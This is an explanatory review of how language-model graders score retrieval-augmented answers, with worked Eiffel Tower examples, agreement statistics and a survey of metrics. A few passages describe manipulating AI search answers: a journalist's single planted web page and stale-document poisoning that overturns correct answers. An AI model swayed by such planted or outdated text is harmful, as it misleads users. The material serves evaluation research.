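# Language Models as Graders of Retrieval-Augmented Answers: Reliability, Cost and Answers That Experts Cannot Check

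## Retrieval-augmented answers and how graders are compared with people

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question from what it learned in training or from documents that a search has just retrieved. The second method, which dates from 2020, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Companies use it when the answer depends on text outside the model's training data, such as hospital records, contracts or recent regulations. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, are probably the most familiar example.

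Teams that build retrieval-augmented systems need to know how often the answers are right. Most now use a second language model, the grader, to read and score each answer. In *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025) surveyed 63 papers on testing these systems and found that 41 used a model as grader, 11 used human evaluators, and only six compared model grades with human ones.

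### The pipeline and its failures

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline that follows common industrial practice. Software splits the documents into short passages, or chunks, and turns each one into a list of numbers (an embedding) that places passages of similar meaning close together. It embeds each question the same way and fetches the nearest passages. Another model compares these passages with the question and reorders them. The language model then receives the question and the best few passages, and writes the answer.

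The right passage may never reach the model. In one case from this pipeline, a document was split just after the sentence stating that a travel firm had launched an online booking platform, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. For a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search step missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country". Leung and colleagues sorted 832 wrong answers by the earliest stage at fault: 239 went wrong at splitting, 262 at search, 59 at reordering and 272 at writing. An automatic procedure assigned these labels and matched human annotators on only 57.8% of the 377 errors that people also examined, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The annotators, however, placed an even larger share of the errors (284 of 377) before the writing stage.

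Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions about South Korean fire-safety law. When the model received exactly the legal provisions that each question needed, a grader accepted 59% of its answers. The share fell to 44% when the model received the five provisions that a real search step returned.

The model can also depart from a passage that search did find. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article in the Miami Herald, describes one case. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own page, which lists him among 165 inductees.

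Passages can also be wrong or out of date, a fault that Leung and colleagues leave out of their count. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on a personal website about an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology reporters. Germain was testing a tip that a single web page can change what AI search tools tell people, according to the interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A day later, Google ranked Germain first among such reporters and cited the contest.

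Outdated pages can mislead a model even when nobody intends to deceive it. South Korea replaced its fire-safety code in 2022, yet Chae and colleagues note that commercial search engines often still rank the old code first. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answer had changed. They then added one outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly unaided. Even when the models were not told to trust it, the document overturned 30% of the right answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model, both freely downloadable. Telling the models to follow the document roughly doubled those rates. In a stress test of the far stronger GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information,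 found that models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passage.

### Correctness and groundedness

Suppose someone asks whether American courts must defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The search step returns a 2019 legal guide explaining the Chevron doctrine, which required courts to defer. The model answers yes and cites the guide. The guide fully supports this answer, but the answer is false because the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024.

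An answer is grounded if the supplied documents support what it says, and correct if it is true. The literature also calls groundedness "faithfulness" or "support", and its meaning varies between fields. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, counts an answer as grounded only if it rests on law that actually governs the question. By that standard the Chevron answer is neither grounded nor correct. Computer scientists generally mean only that the answer adheres to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. A grader can check groundedness in this sense without knowing any law. The same study records a real case similar to the Chevron example, in which a tool cited a genuine decision that still stands but relied on its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has overturned.

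The opposite combination, a correct answer without proper support, is common. Oumi, a start-up that sells grading tools, tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, using one grader for correctness and another for support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that of 1,609 overviews, 9% were wrong, 39% were right with every claim supported, and 52% were right but contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. The 52% figure depends on counting every side remark as a claim. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tested systems that answer from stored conversations, found that differences in groundedness between systems shrank considerably when the grader checked only the claims that made up the final answer.

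In practice, a test measures correctness by comparing the answer with a reference answer from the test set's author, so the measure is only as good as the reference. Google objected to Oumi's study partly on the ground that SimpleQA contains errors. Still, having a reference matters more than anything else for how far a grader's verdicts should be trusted, because the grader then only has to compare two texts instead of working out the answer itself.

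### From string matching to model graders

For years, researchers compared answers with reference answers using programs much simpler than a language model. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a listed reference answer. If the reference is "Bern", it rejects the correct answer "The capital of Switzerland is Bern". A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference, including the wrong answer "Zurich, not Bern".

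String matching made large errors. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) scored five systems by string matching and by hand on Natural Questions, a standard question set. String matching marked 61.8% of one system's answers correct, while people marked 80.3% correct. Another system ranked last by string matching but third by human judgment. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) traced most such failures to differences in wording. The problem persists, and *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing failed answers, includes an error category for answers that are right in meaning but fail exact match.

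People easily see past differences in wording. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), three human judges graded 1,200 answers to trivia questions, and each agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. But human grading is slow and expensive, and a developer who changes the search step every week would have to pay for it every week. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, concluded that a prompted language model was a reasonable substitute for human graders on short factual questions but could not detect unattributable claims in long answers.

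### Measuring agreement

A language model that replaces human graders needs to be checked against them. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which the model and a person give the same verdict. Chae and colleagues publish the full table behind such a figure. They took questions from a public petition portal and used the official replies of South Korea's National Fire Agency as reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers and also graded them. For each grade, it received the question, the official reply and the answer, and returned a 1 or a 0. Two of the researchers then rated answers by hand.

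| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. Part of that is luck, since two raters who each accept most answers will often coincide without reading them. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would give. In the notation of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents,

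κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>),

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement to expect if each rater handed out verdicts at their usual rate but at random. Here both would accept an answer by chance in 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of cases and both would reject it in 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.553. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. As for what counts as good, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common bar for strong agreement between human annotators and adds that many texts ask for 0.80. The two researchers reached 0.88 with each other.

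The grader looks respectable by both measures, yet it scores the system at 62.1%, where people give it 72.0%. It rejects many answers that people accept and almost never does the reverse, so few of its errors cancel out. Agreement depends on the total of the two kinds of error (11.7 points), while the bias in the score depends on the difference between them (9.9 points). A grader that made the same number of errors, half in each direction, would still have 88.3% agreement and would score the system correctly, but its kappa would fall to 0.71. Someone choosing between the two graders by kappa would therefore pick the one whose score is 9.9 points too low.

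It is fairly clear that the grader was strict because it treated the agency's official replies as complete, when they are often terse. One question was whether any spots on open-air vehicle ramps could go without fire detectors. The agency pointed to one likely exemption and advised consulting the local fire station, while GPT-4o listed all the exemptions in the technical standard. The human raters accepted GPT-4o's answer, but the grader did not. GPT-4o was evidently not generous overall in grading its own answers, though it may still have favoured them to some extent. The human verdicts are also open to question. In the one published case where the grader accepted an answer that people rejected, the paper's own commentary defends the answer as sound advice. A modest number of human labels can correct a biased score if someone can supply them.

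Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), domain experts checking annotations agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. Almost every label was "correct", so chance alone would have produced nearly the same agreement. The automatic procedure of Leung and colleagues agreed with people only 57.8% of the time, but this gives a kappa of about 0.41, because chance agreement is less likely with four stages to choose from. Percentage agreement and kappa are therefore hard to interpret separately. Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but computes chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates. For the fire-safety table, it is also 0.74. Thakur and colleagues also found that graders with more than 90% agreement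 could still differ from the human score by more than ten points.

Many graders give marks on a scale instead of a verdict, and researchers usually report how well these marks correlate with people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists correlation, agreement rate and kappa as the three widely used measures in its field. Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of the two sets of marks by the product of their standard deviations, giving a number between −1 and 1. Spearman's does the same with ranks. A grader that marks every answer ten points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them, so a high correlation does not show that the marks are right.

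Often, though, a developer only wants to know which of several systems is best. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the systems agree. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. The five systems in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* form ten pairs. On Natural Questions, the rankings from string matching and from people agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. On TriviaQA, another question set, the two rankings are identical, so tau is 1, even though string matching still scores the leading system nearly five points too low.

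A poor grader can thus rank models well if it is equally poor at grading all of them. Among nine models that Thakur and colleagues tested, a crude check for whether an answer contains the reference reached a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, although its Scott's pi was only 0.64. But the nine ranged from small open models to GPT-4 Turbo, and differences that large are easy to detect. Ranking two versions of the same system, one with a slightly better search step, would be a harder test.

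### When the test-set author cannot check the answer

All these measures depend on a person being able to judge whether an answer is right, and the test-set author may lack the training to do so. The two researchers who rated the fire-safety answers were not legal specialists. Chae and colleagues explain that the two could rate reliably because each question came with the official reply and the relevant provisions. Without these, the raters would have had to work out for themselves, for example, whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area that decides if a storey is "windowless", a status that brings costly equipment requirements. For the definition of floor area, the decree on windowless storeys refers to a decree under the Building Act, which measures to the centrelines of the walls. A layperson would be unlikely to know to look there.

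Time is a separate obstacle, even for people with the right training. *Hallucination-Free?* points out that to catch an answer that misuses a real source, a reader has to open each citation, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. People can manage this for a few dozen answers. Oumi, for instance, checked its support grader by hand on a sample of 25 accurate overviews.

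Experts may also disagree. Legal questions often have no single answer, since judges build the law up case by case and lawyers read the same line of cases differently. One expert's label is therefore one defensible opinion, and a grader that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. People also disagree on narrower tasks. Two PhD students sorted 200 answers as current, outdated or unclear for Ahmed and colleagues. They initially agreed on only 76%, and a third person settled the rest.

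Finally, the answer may not exist yet. If a legal point is new, there may be no documents that settle it. A lawyer can judge whether an answer's reasoning is competent and its citations are sound, but has nothing to check the conclusion against until a court rules.

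## How a model grades an answer, step by step

A grader receives a prompt that contains instructions, the question, the answer and anything else the procedure uses. It returns a rating, a verdict or a list of verdicts, and a few lines of code turn that output into a score. Depending on the procedure, the answer in the following example can score anything from 0 to 1.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How tall is the Eiffel Tower, and when did it open? |
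| Passage 1, from a 2019 guidebook | The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall. |
| Passage 2, from an encyclopedia | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to the World's Fair in Paris. |
| Reference answer | It is 330 metres tall and opened in 1889. |
| Answer to grade | The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall (passage 1). It opened in 1889 as the entrance to the World's Fair (passages 1 and 2). It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930 (passage 2). |

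The guidebook was right when it came out, but a new antenna raised the tower from 324 to 330 metres in 2022. The answer's first sentence is therefore false, although passage 1 supports it. The second sentence is true, and passage 2 supports it on its own. The third is also true, since New York's Chrysler Building overtook the tower in 1930, but neither passage mentions it. The scores below assume a grader that follows its instructions exactly, so they show the effect of the procedure alone.

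### Comparing the answer with the reference

Answer Accuracy is about as simple as a reference-based metric gets. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, a documentation page of the open-source testing toolkit Ragas, the grader receives the question, the answer and the reference, but not the passages. It returns 4 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 2 if it matches in part, and 0 if it is inaccurate or addresses a different question. A second prompt then swaps the roles of the two texts, so that the grader rates the reference against the answer. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, who used the metric to compare 54 graders with people, explain the swap as a protection against positional bias, a grader's tendency to favour a text because of where it stands in the prompt. With S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> for the two ratings,

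score = ½ × (S<sub>1</sub>/4 + S<sub>2</sub>/4).

The Eiffel Tower answer has the right year and the wrong height, so both prompts should return 2, and the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If one rating is unusable, the program uses the other. The grader gives no reasons, so a developer who sees 0.5 cannot tell which part of the answer is wrong. Another metric in the toolkit, Answer Correctness, does show this by splitting both texts into single statements before comparing them, but it needs a third call and far more text.

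Many answers surround their conclusion with explanation, which some researchers remove before grading. *Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) uses one call to extract the final answer and another to grade it. The first call receives the question and the full answer and returns only the final answer, here something like "324 metres; 1889". The second receives the question, the reference and the shortened answer, and returns a verdict, a score between 0 and 1, and a short rationale. The second prompt contains detailed scoring rules. A count that is off by one scores 0. If the reference is a list of L items, the score starts at 1 and drops by 1/L for each missing or extra item. Clear aliases and alternative spellings of a name count as correct.

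If "324 metres; 1889" is treated as a list of two items, it lacks one correct item and adds a wrong one, so it loses 0.5 twice and scores 0. An answer that gave only the year would lose 0.5 once and score 0.5. These rules deduct more for a wrong height than for a missing one, whereas Answer Accuracy would probably give both answers a 2. Scores from two papers can therefore measure quite different things, even if both papers report that a model graded answers against references.

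Both procedures treat the reference as true and complete. If the test-set author had copied the height from the 2019 guidebook, the false answer would earn full marks and a system with newer documents would lose marks. A more common problem is a correct answer that goes beyond the reference. If a system gives the right height and year and adds that the tower held the height record until 1930, the first Answer Accuracy prompt might return 4. But in the second prompt the grader examines the reference, which doesn't mention the record, so it might return 2 and lower the score to 0.75. The terse official replies in the South Korean fire-safety study caused a similar problem. Extracting the final answer avoids most of this problem, but it discards every side remark without checking whether it is true.

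### Checking the answer against the passages

Developers often have no reference answers at all. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, proposed metrics that work without them. The best known is faithfulness, their name for groundedness, and it takes two calls. In the first, the model receives the question and the answer and breaks each sentence into one or more short statements. In the second, it receives the passages and the statements, writes a brief explanation for each statement and ends with a yes or a no. The score is

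F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the passages support. The current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives the same steps and formula.

The example contains four statements:

| Statement | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is 324 metres tall. | Yes | No |
| It opened in 1889. | Yes | Yes |
| It was the entrance to the World's Fair. | Yes | Yes |
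| It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930. | No | Yes |

Three of the four statements have support, so F is 0.75. The unsupported statement, about 1930, lowers the score even though it is true. The false height does not lower it because an outdated source supports it, as with the Chevron answer. The grader has made no mistake here. Terminology can hide the difference between support and truth. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a grading tool of the same name that labels unsupported claims "hallucinated", so the tool would call the true sentence about 1930 hallucinated and the false height supported.

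RAGVUE splits and checks the answer in a single call. It accepts paraphrases but requires names and dates to match the passages exactly, because systems often swap one person or year for another. Ragas also offers a quicker metric, Response Groundedness, which skips the splitting. The model rates the whole answer 0, 1 or 2 under each of two differently worded prompts, and the program halves the ratings and averages them. A partly supported answer gets 1 both times, so the Eiffel Tower answer scores 0.5 instead of 0.75.

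Other versions use smaller models for part of the work. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a version of faithfulness that detects unsupported claims with HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier from Vectara. In *Deepchecks*, Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) describe their company's commercial product. A small model picks out the factual statements, then the software finds the most relevant passages for each statement and scores how well they support it. The number of passages the grader reads at once can also change the result. The version of the Ragas metric in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) checks each statement against one document at a time, because the model it uses cannot process all the documents together. The statement "The 324-metre tower opened in 1889" would fail such a check, since neither passage contains both facts.

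Groundedness also says nothing about omissions. The answer "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" scores a perfect 1 while leaving half the question unanswered. Es and colleagues added a separate metric, answer relevance, to catch this. The grader receives only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. The program turns these and the original question into embeddings and averages the similarities:

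AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, q<sub>i</sub>),

where q is the original question, q<sub>i</sub> is one of the generated questions and sim is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. From the short answer the grader would write "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", which is close to the original question but not the same. The metric disregards truth by design. An answer of 324 metres and an answer of 330 metres lead to the same generated questions and so to the same score.

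The toolkit has two further metrics for the search step, context recall and context precision. Context recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved passages support. The reference makes two claims, 330 metres and 1889, and the passages support only the second, so context recall is 0.5. This metric reveals the outdated guidebook because it compares the passages with the reference. Context precision measures how well the search step put useful passages at the top. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, combines these two metrics with faithfulness and answer relevance so that a user can distinguish a failed search from a badly written answer. For the Eiffel Tower question, faithfulness of 0.75 with context recall of 0.5 would suggest checking the documents first.

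### Checking the citations

Faithfulness is measured against all the retrieved passages together, regardless of which passage the answer cites for each sentence. A reader who wants to verify a sentence will open the cited source, so separate measures check each citation. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people checked the citations by hand. A month later, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the check with a model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another.

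Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that cite at least one passage and follow from their cited passages combined. In the example, the first two sentences pass, but the third fails because passage 2 does not mention the height record. Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67.

Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation is irrelevant if the passage cannot support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support it just as well without it. A citation counts towards precision if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has passed the recall test. The example has four citations:

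- Passage 1 for the height counts, because it supports the sentence.
- Passage 1 for the opening does not count. It says nothing about 1889, and passage 2 is enough.
- Passage 2 for the opening counts.
- Passage 2 for the record does not count, because its sentence has already failed.

Precision is 2/4, or 0.5. A second passage that fully supports a sentence still gets credit, so an answer doesn't need to use the smallest possible set of citations. Gao and colleagues point out that readers may want several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

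The rule is harsher on a passage that supports only part of a sentence. If passage 1 had mentioned the opening in 1889 but not the World's Fair, it would still count as irrelevant, since passage 2 covers both. *ALiiCE* (2024), which checks single claims instead of whole sentences, gives an example of this kind, where the older rule rejects a reasonable citation. Citation scores are also easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also measured fluency and correctness.

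The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a version with partial credit. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences in the answer. In the paper's example, one sentence has partial support, a second has full support and a third has no citation, so precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

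To save work, however, the assessors check only the first passage that each sentence cites. The second Eiffel Tower sentence cites passage 1 before passage 2, so it gets no points, and both measures come to 1/3. If it cited passage 2 first, both would be 2/3. Developers could therefore raise their system's scores by listing the strongest source first, an order that readers might well appreciate too.

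### Counting nuggets

A single reference answer works well for a question about a height or a date, but less well for one like "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", which users typed into Microsoft's search engine Bing and which good answers can treat in many ways. For such questions, TREC uses nuggets, which are short facts that a good answer should contain. In the method Voorhees described for TREC's 2003 question-answering contest, a human assessor listed the nuggets, decided which were vital, and then read all the answers to see which nuggets each one contained.

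Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, gave both jobs to GPT-4o. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads passages that an assessor or another model has judged at least related to the question. It builds up a list of nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, revising it as it goes and keeping at most 30.
2. A second prompt labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
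3. A third prompt contains the question, the answer under test and up to ten nuggets. The model marks each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer.
4. The program computes the strict vital score, V<sub>strict</sub> = (vital nuggets with full support) / (all vital nuggets). Partial support earns nothing.

In nugget scoring, "support" means that the answer contains the nugget, whereas in a groundedness check it means that the passages back up the answer.

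A well-informed author might write three nuggets: the tower is 330 metres tall (vital), it opened in 1889 (vital), and it was the entrance to the World's Fair (okay). The answer contains the second and third, so its strict vital score is 1/2, and a strict score over all three nuggets would be 2/3. Partial support earns no credit under strict scoring. In the paper's example on the slave trade, four vital nuggets are printed for one answer, and the model labelled two as fully supported, one as partly supported and one as unsupported, which gives 2/4. The partly supported nugget was that African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, while the answer mentioned economic benefits more vaguely.

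Now suppose that GPT-4o writes the Eiffel Tower list from the two retrieved passages. The prompt tells it to use only the passages and its existing list, so the first vital nugget becomes "The tower is 324 metres tall". The same answer then contains both vital nuggets and scores 1. An automatic nugget list can be no more accurate than the documents it is drawn from. This kind of error is less likely at TREC, where the pool of relevant passages comes from many systems and would probably include a newer page about the tower. The list might then contain both heights, and someone would have to notice the conflict.

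Human assessors can check the model's list of nuggets. The first report on the method, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), included a version in which NIST assessors edited the model's list by adding, removing and merging nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues measured about an hour per question to edit a draft list and about two and a half hours to write one from scratch, but the finished list can be used to grade any number of systems.

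Nugget scoring measures only whether an answer contains the required facts, so false additions don't lower the score. The Eiffel Tower answer loses as much for giving the wrong height as it would for leaving the height out. An answer that gave both 324 and 330 metres would quite possibly get full marks, because it includes the required fact. Pradeep and colleagues say that their score measures only recall, and TREC runs its citation check alongside it.

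The 2025 contest moved to longer questions with several parts, so Upadhyay and colleagues match each nugget to a part of the question and count that part as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower answer covers one of two parts. Several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, now propose the nuggets. GPT-4.1 then merges the lists and marks the answers. RAGVUE's completeness metric looks similar but needs no nuggets. Its grader derives the parts from the question alone and checks whether the answer addresses each one. The Eiffel Tower answer addresses both height and opening date, so it would score 1 even though it gets the height wrong.

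*A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems* (Dietz, 2024) replaces nuggets with exam questions. The grader tries to answer a question such as "How tall is the tower?" using only the system's answer, and a second step compares the result with the known solution. If the system's answer gives 324 metres and the known solution is 330, the item is marked wrong. If there is no known solution, the software can still extract "324 metres" for a person to check.

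### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

In rubric scoring, the grader receives the question, the answer and a description of what each mark means, and it returns a mark, usually with reasons. Han and colleagues name two early examples. G-Eval (2023) prompted a general model to reason through written criteria and fill in a form. Prometheus (2024) was a smaller model trained specifically to apply whatever rubric the user supplied.

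A rubric for the example might award 5 marks for the correct height and year with no unsupported claims, 3 if one of the two facts is wrong, and 1 if both are. If the rubric's author includes the figures they know to be correct, 330 and 1889, the grader only has to compare the answer with them, and it should return 3. If the rubric says only that the height must be correct, the grader needs another source for the height. It can take 324 from passage 1, or it can use what it learned in training, which may or may not include the new antenna.

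The wording of the levels is a second difficulty. Dietz's software can rate how well a text covers a nugget on a scale from 0 to 5. A 3 means the text mentions the fact with some inaccuracies or too little detail, a 2 means it mentions the fact briefly with significant omissions or inaccuracies, and a 1 means the mention is minimal and largely inaccurate. For the nugget "The tower is 330 metres tall", an answer of 324 metres could reasonably receive any of the three, because it is wrong but off by less than 2%. An author who cares about the difference between close and correct has to write it into the rubric. A rubric also cannot catch faults that its criteria leave out. For example, RAGVUE's clarity metric rates grammar, flow and readability, so the Eiffel Tower answer would do well on it.

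In pairwise comparison, the grader receives the question and two answers and picks the better one instead of giving marks. According to Han and colleagues, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two 2023 tests of general-purpose chatbots, established this format and showed that an answer's position and length influence graders. A developer can check for the effect of position by running each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the grader picks a different answer the second time, it has no stable preference between them.

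Suppose the rival answer is "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall and opened in 1889". A grader with the reference should choose it. A grader that has only the two passages, and is told to reward answers they support, has good reason to choose the longer answer with 324 metres, because passage 1 contradicts the rival. The winner depends on whether the author supplied the correct height. If both answers had given 324 metres, the grader would still have picked a winner, and its output would not have shown that both were wrong.

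Asking for one overall judgment may also be less reliable than breaking the task into parts. Es and colleagues tried three ways of finding the more faithful of two answers to each of 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. Checking each answer statement by statement matched human judgments 95% of the time, compared with 72% for scoring the answers from 0 to 10 and 54% for choosing between them directly. The grader was GPT-3.5, however, and current models are much stronger.

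### What each procedure requires

Every procedure that included the correct height deducted marks for the wrong height in the answer. None of the procedures that relied on the two passages did, and any marks they deducted were for the true sentence about 1930 or for a misplaced citation. The procedures differ just as much in what the test-set author has to supply.

| Procedure | Score for the example | What the author supplies besides the question | Model calls per answer |
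|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Accuracy | 0.5 | Reference answer | 2 |
| Extract the final answer, then judge | 0 | Reference answer | 2 |
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | Nothing | 2 |
| Citation recall and precision | 0.67 and 0.5 | Nothing | 5 short checks by a small model |
| Strict vital score, author's nuggets | 0.5 | Nugget list | 1 |
| Strict vital score, nuggets from the two passages | 1 | Nothing | 1, after building the list |
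| Rubric with the facts written in | 3 out of 5 | Criteria and correct facts | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | A winner, no score | Nothing, or a reference answer | 2, one for each order |

The number of calls can grow quickly. Grading an answer against a full list of 20 nuggets takes two calls instead of one. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 90 calls per question if the grader sees each of the 45 pairs in both orders, while Answer Accuracy would need 20. A call that returns only a number also costs less than one that returns a list of explained verdicts.

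The Ragas metrics are widely used in 2026. NVIDIA recommends them, including Answer Accuracy, to companies that deploy its ready-made retrieval system, and Databricks, which sells data and AI software, includes Answer Accuracy and Faithfulness among its built-in scorers. However, a metric's calculation can change while its name stays the same. In the 2023 paper, context relevance was the share of retrieved sentences that the grader picked out as necessary for answering the question. The current Ragas toolkit computes it from two overall ratings between 0 and 2. A guidebook page with one useful sentence in ten would have scored 0.1 under the old definition but could score 1 under the new one.

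## Agreement with human graders who hold the correct answer

In most studies that compare language models with human graders, both receive the question, the answer and a reference answer, and both decide how well the two answers match. This is the easiest form of the task. Even so, published values of Cohen's kappa range from 0.25 to 0.96, and a study that may have withheld the reference from its model grader reports 0.14. The choice of model explains part of that range, but the type of question, the marking scale and the human graders seem to explain at least as much.

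### Fifty-four graders and the same 1,994 answers

*Judge's Verdict*, by Han and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the broadest of these comparisons. Its questions come from six datasets covering encyclopedia articles, conversations, technical support, PDF files and company documents. Four open models wrote the answers with no documents, with retrieved passages or with the passages known to contain the answer. The 54 model graders scored all 1,994 answers with the Answer Accuracy metric. Three human annotators also scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the same reference answer. The annotators had degrees and earlier experience of such work, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks to qualify. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

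To enter the paper's top tier, a grader has to pass two tests. Its scores must correlate at 0.80 or more with the average of the three human scores, which 36 of the 54 managed. The researchers then average the grader's kappa with each annotator and compute

z = (κ<sub>grader</sub> − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between annotators. A z between −1 and 1 means that the grader agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Of the 36 graders, 23 fell inside this range and four above it, which makes 27 in the top tier.

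The kappa test is meant to catch graders that correlate well with people but are always too harsh, such as the paper's imaginary grader with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45. No real grader in the study had nearly so large a gap. All 36 that passed the correlation test had a kappa of at least 0.709, and the two measures ranked the graders in nearly the same order. The measures differ most clearly among the weak graders. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B, both correlate with people at 0.67, but their kappas are 0.53 and 0.62. Among the better graders, the kappa test mainly acted as a stricter cutoff, removing nine, including OpenAI's GPT-4o (kappa 0.728) and GPT-5-chat (kappa 0.720).

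The border of the top tier is not very meaningful, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in this ranking are best ignored. The border's σ comes from only three pairs of annotators, and halving the permitted distance would shrink the tier from 27 graders to 18. Qwen2.5-32B makes the tier with a kappa of 0.753, although Mixtral 8x7B misses it with 0.754. The published z-scores also do not follow from the printed formula. Qwen3-30B has a z of almost zero, even though its kappa of 0.780 is below the human mean of 0.801. According to the appendix, the human baseline shifts with the model under test, but the formula omits this step.

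Four graders agreed with the annotators better than the annotators agreed with one another, though the lead was small, with 0.813 for the best grader against 0.801 for people. Han and colleagues call these graders "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or miss nuances that people notice. Another possible explanation is that the graders make fewer careless mistakes. Suppose that three people each give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, with only two verdicts to choose from. Any two of them will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, while a grader that always gives the right verdict will agree with each of them on 90%.

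Once a model is large enough, its size does not decide how well it grades. Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), made the top tier, while GPT-4o did not. In the Llama 3.1 family, kappa rises from 0.730 at 8 billion parameters to 0.798 at 70 billion, then slips to 0.790 at 405 billion. Google's Gemma 3 goes from 0.560 at 1 billion to 0.686 at 12 billion and 0.812 at 27 billion. The smallest Llama 3.2 graded at chance level. Han and colleagues credit training for the remaining differences, which is plausible, but they did not vary the training of any model. All 54 graders also date from 2025 or earlier.

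### Questions with less definite answers

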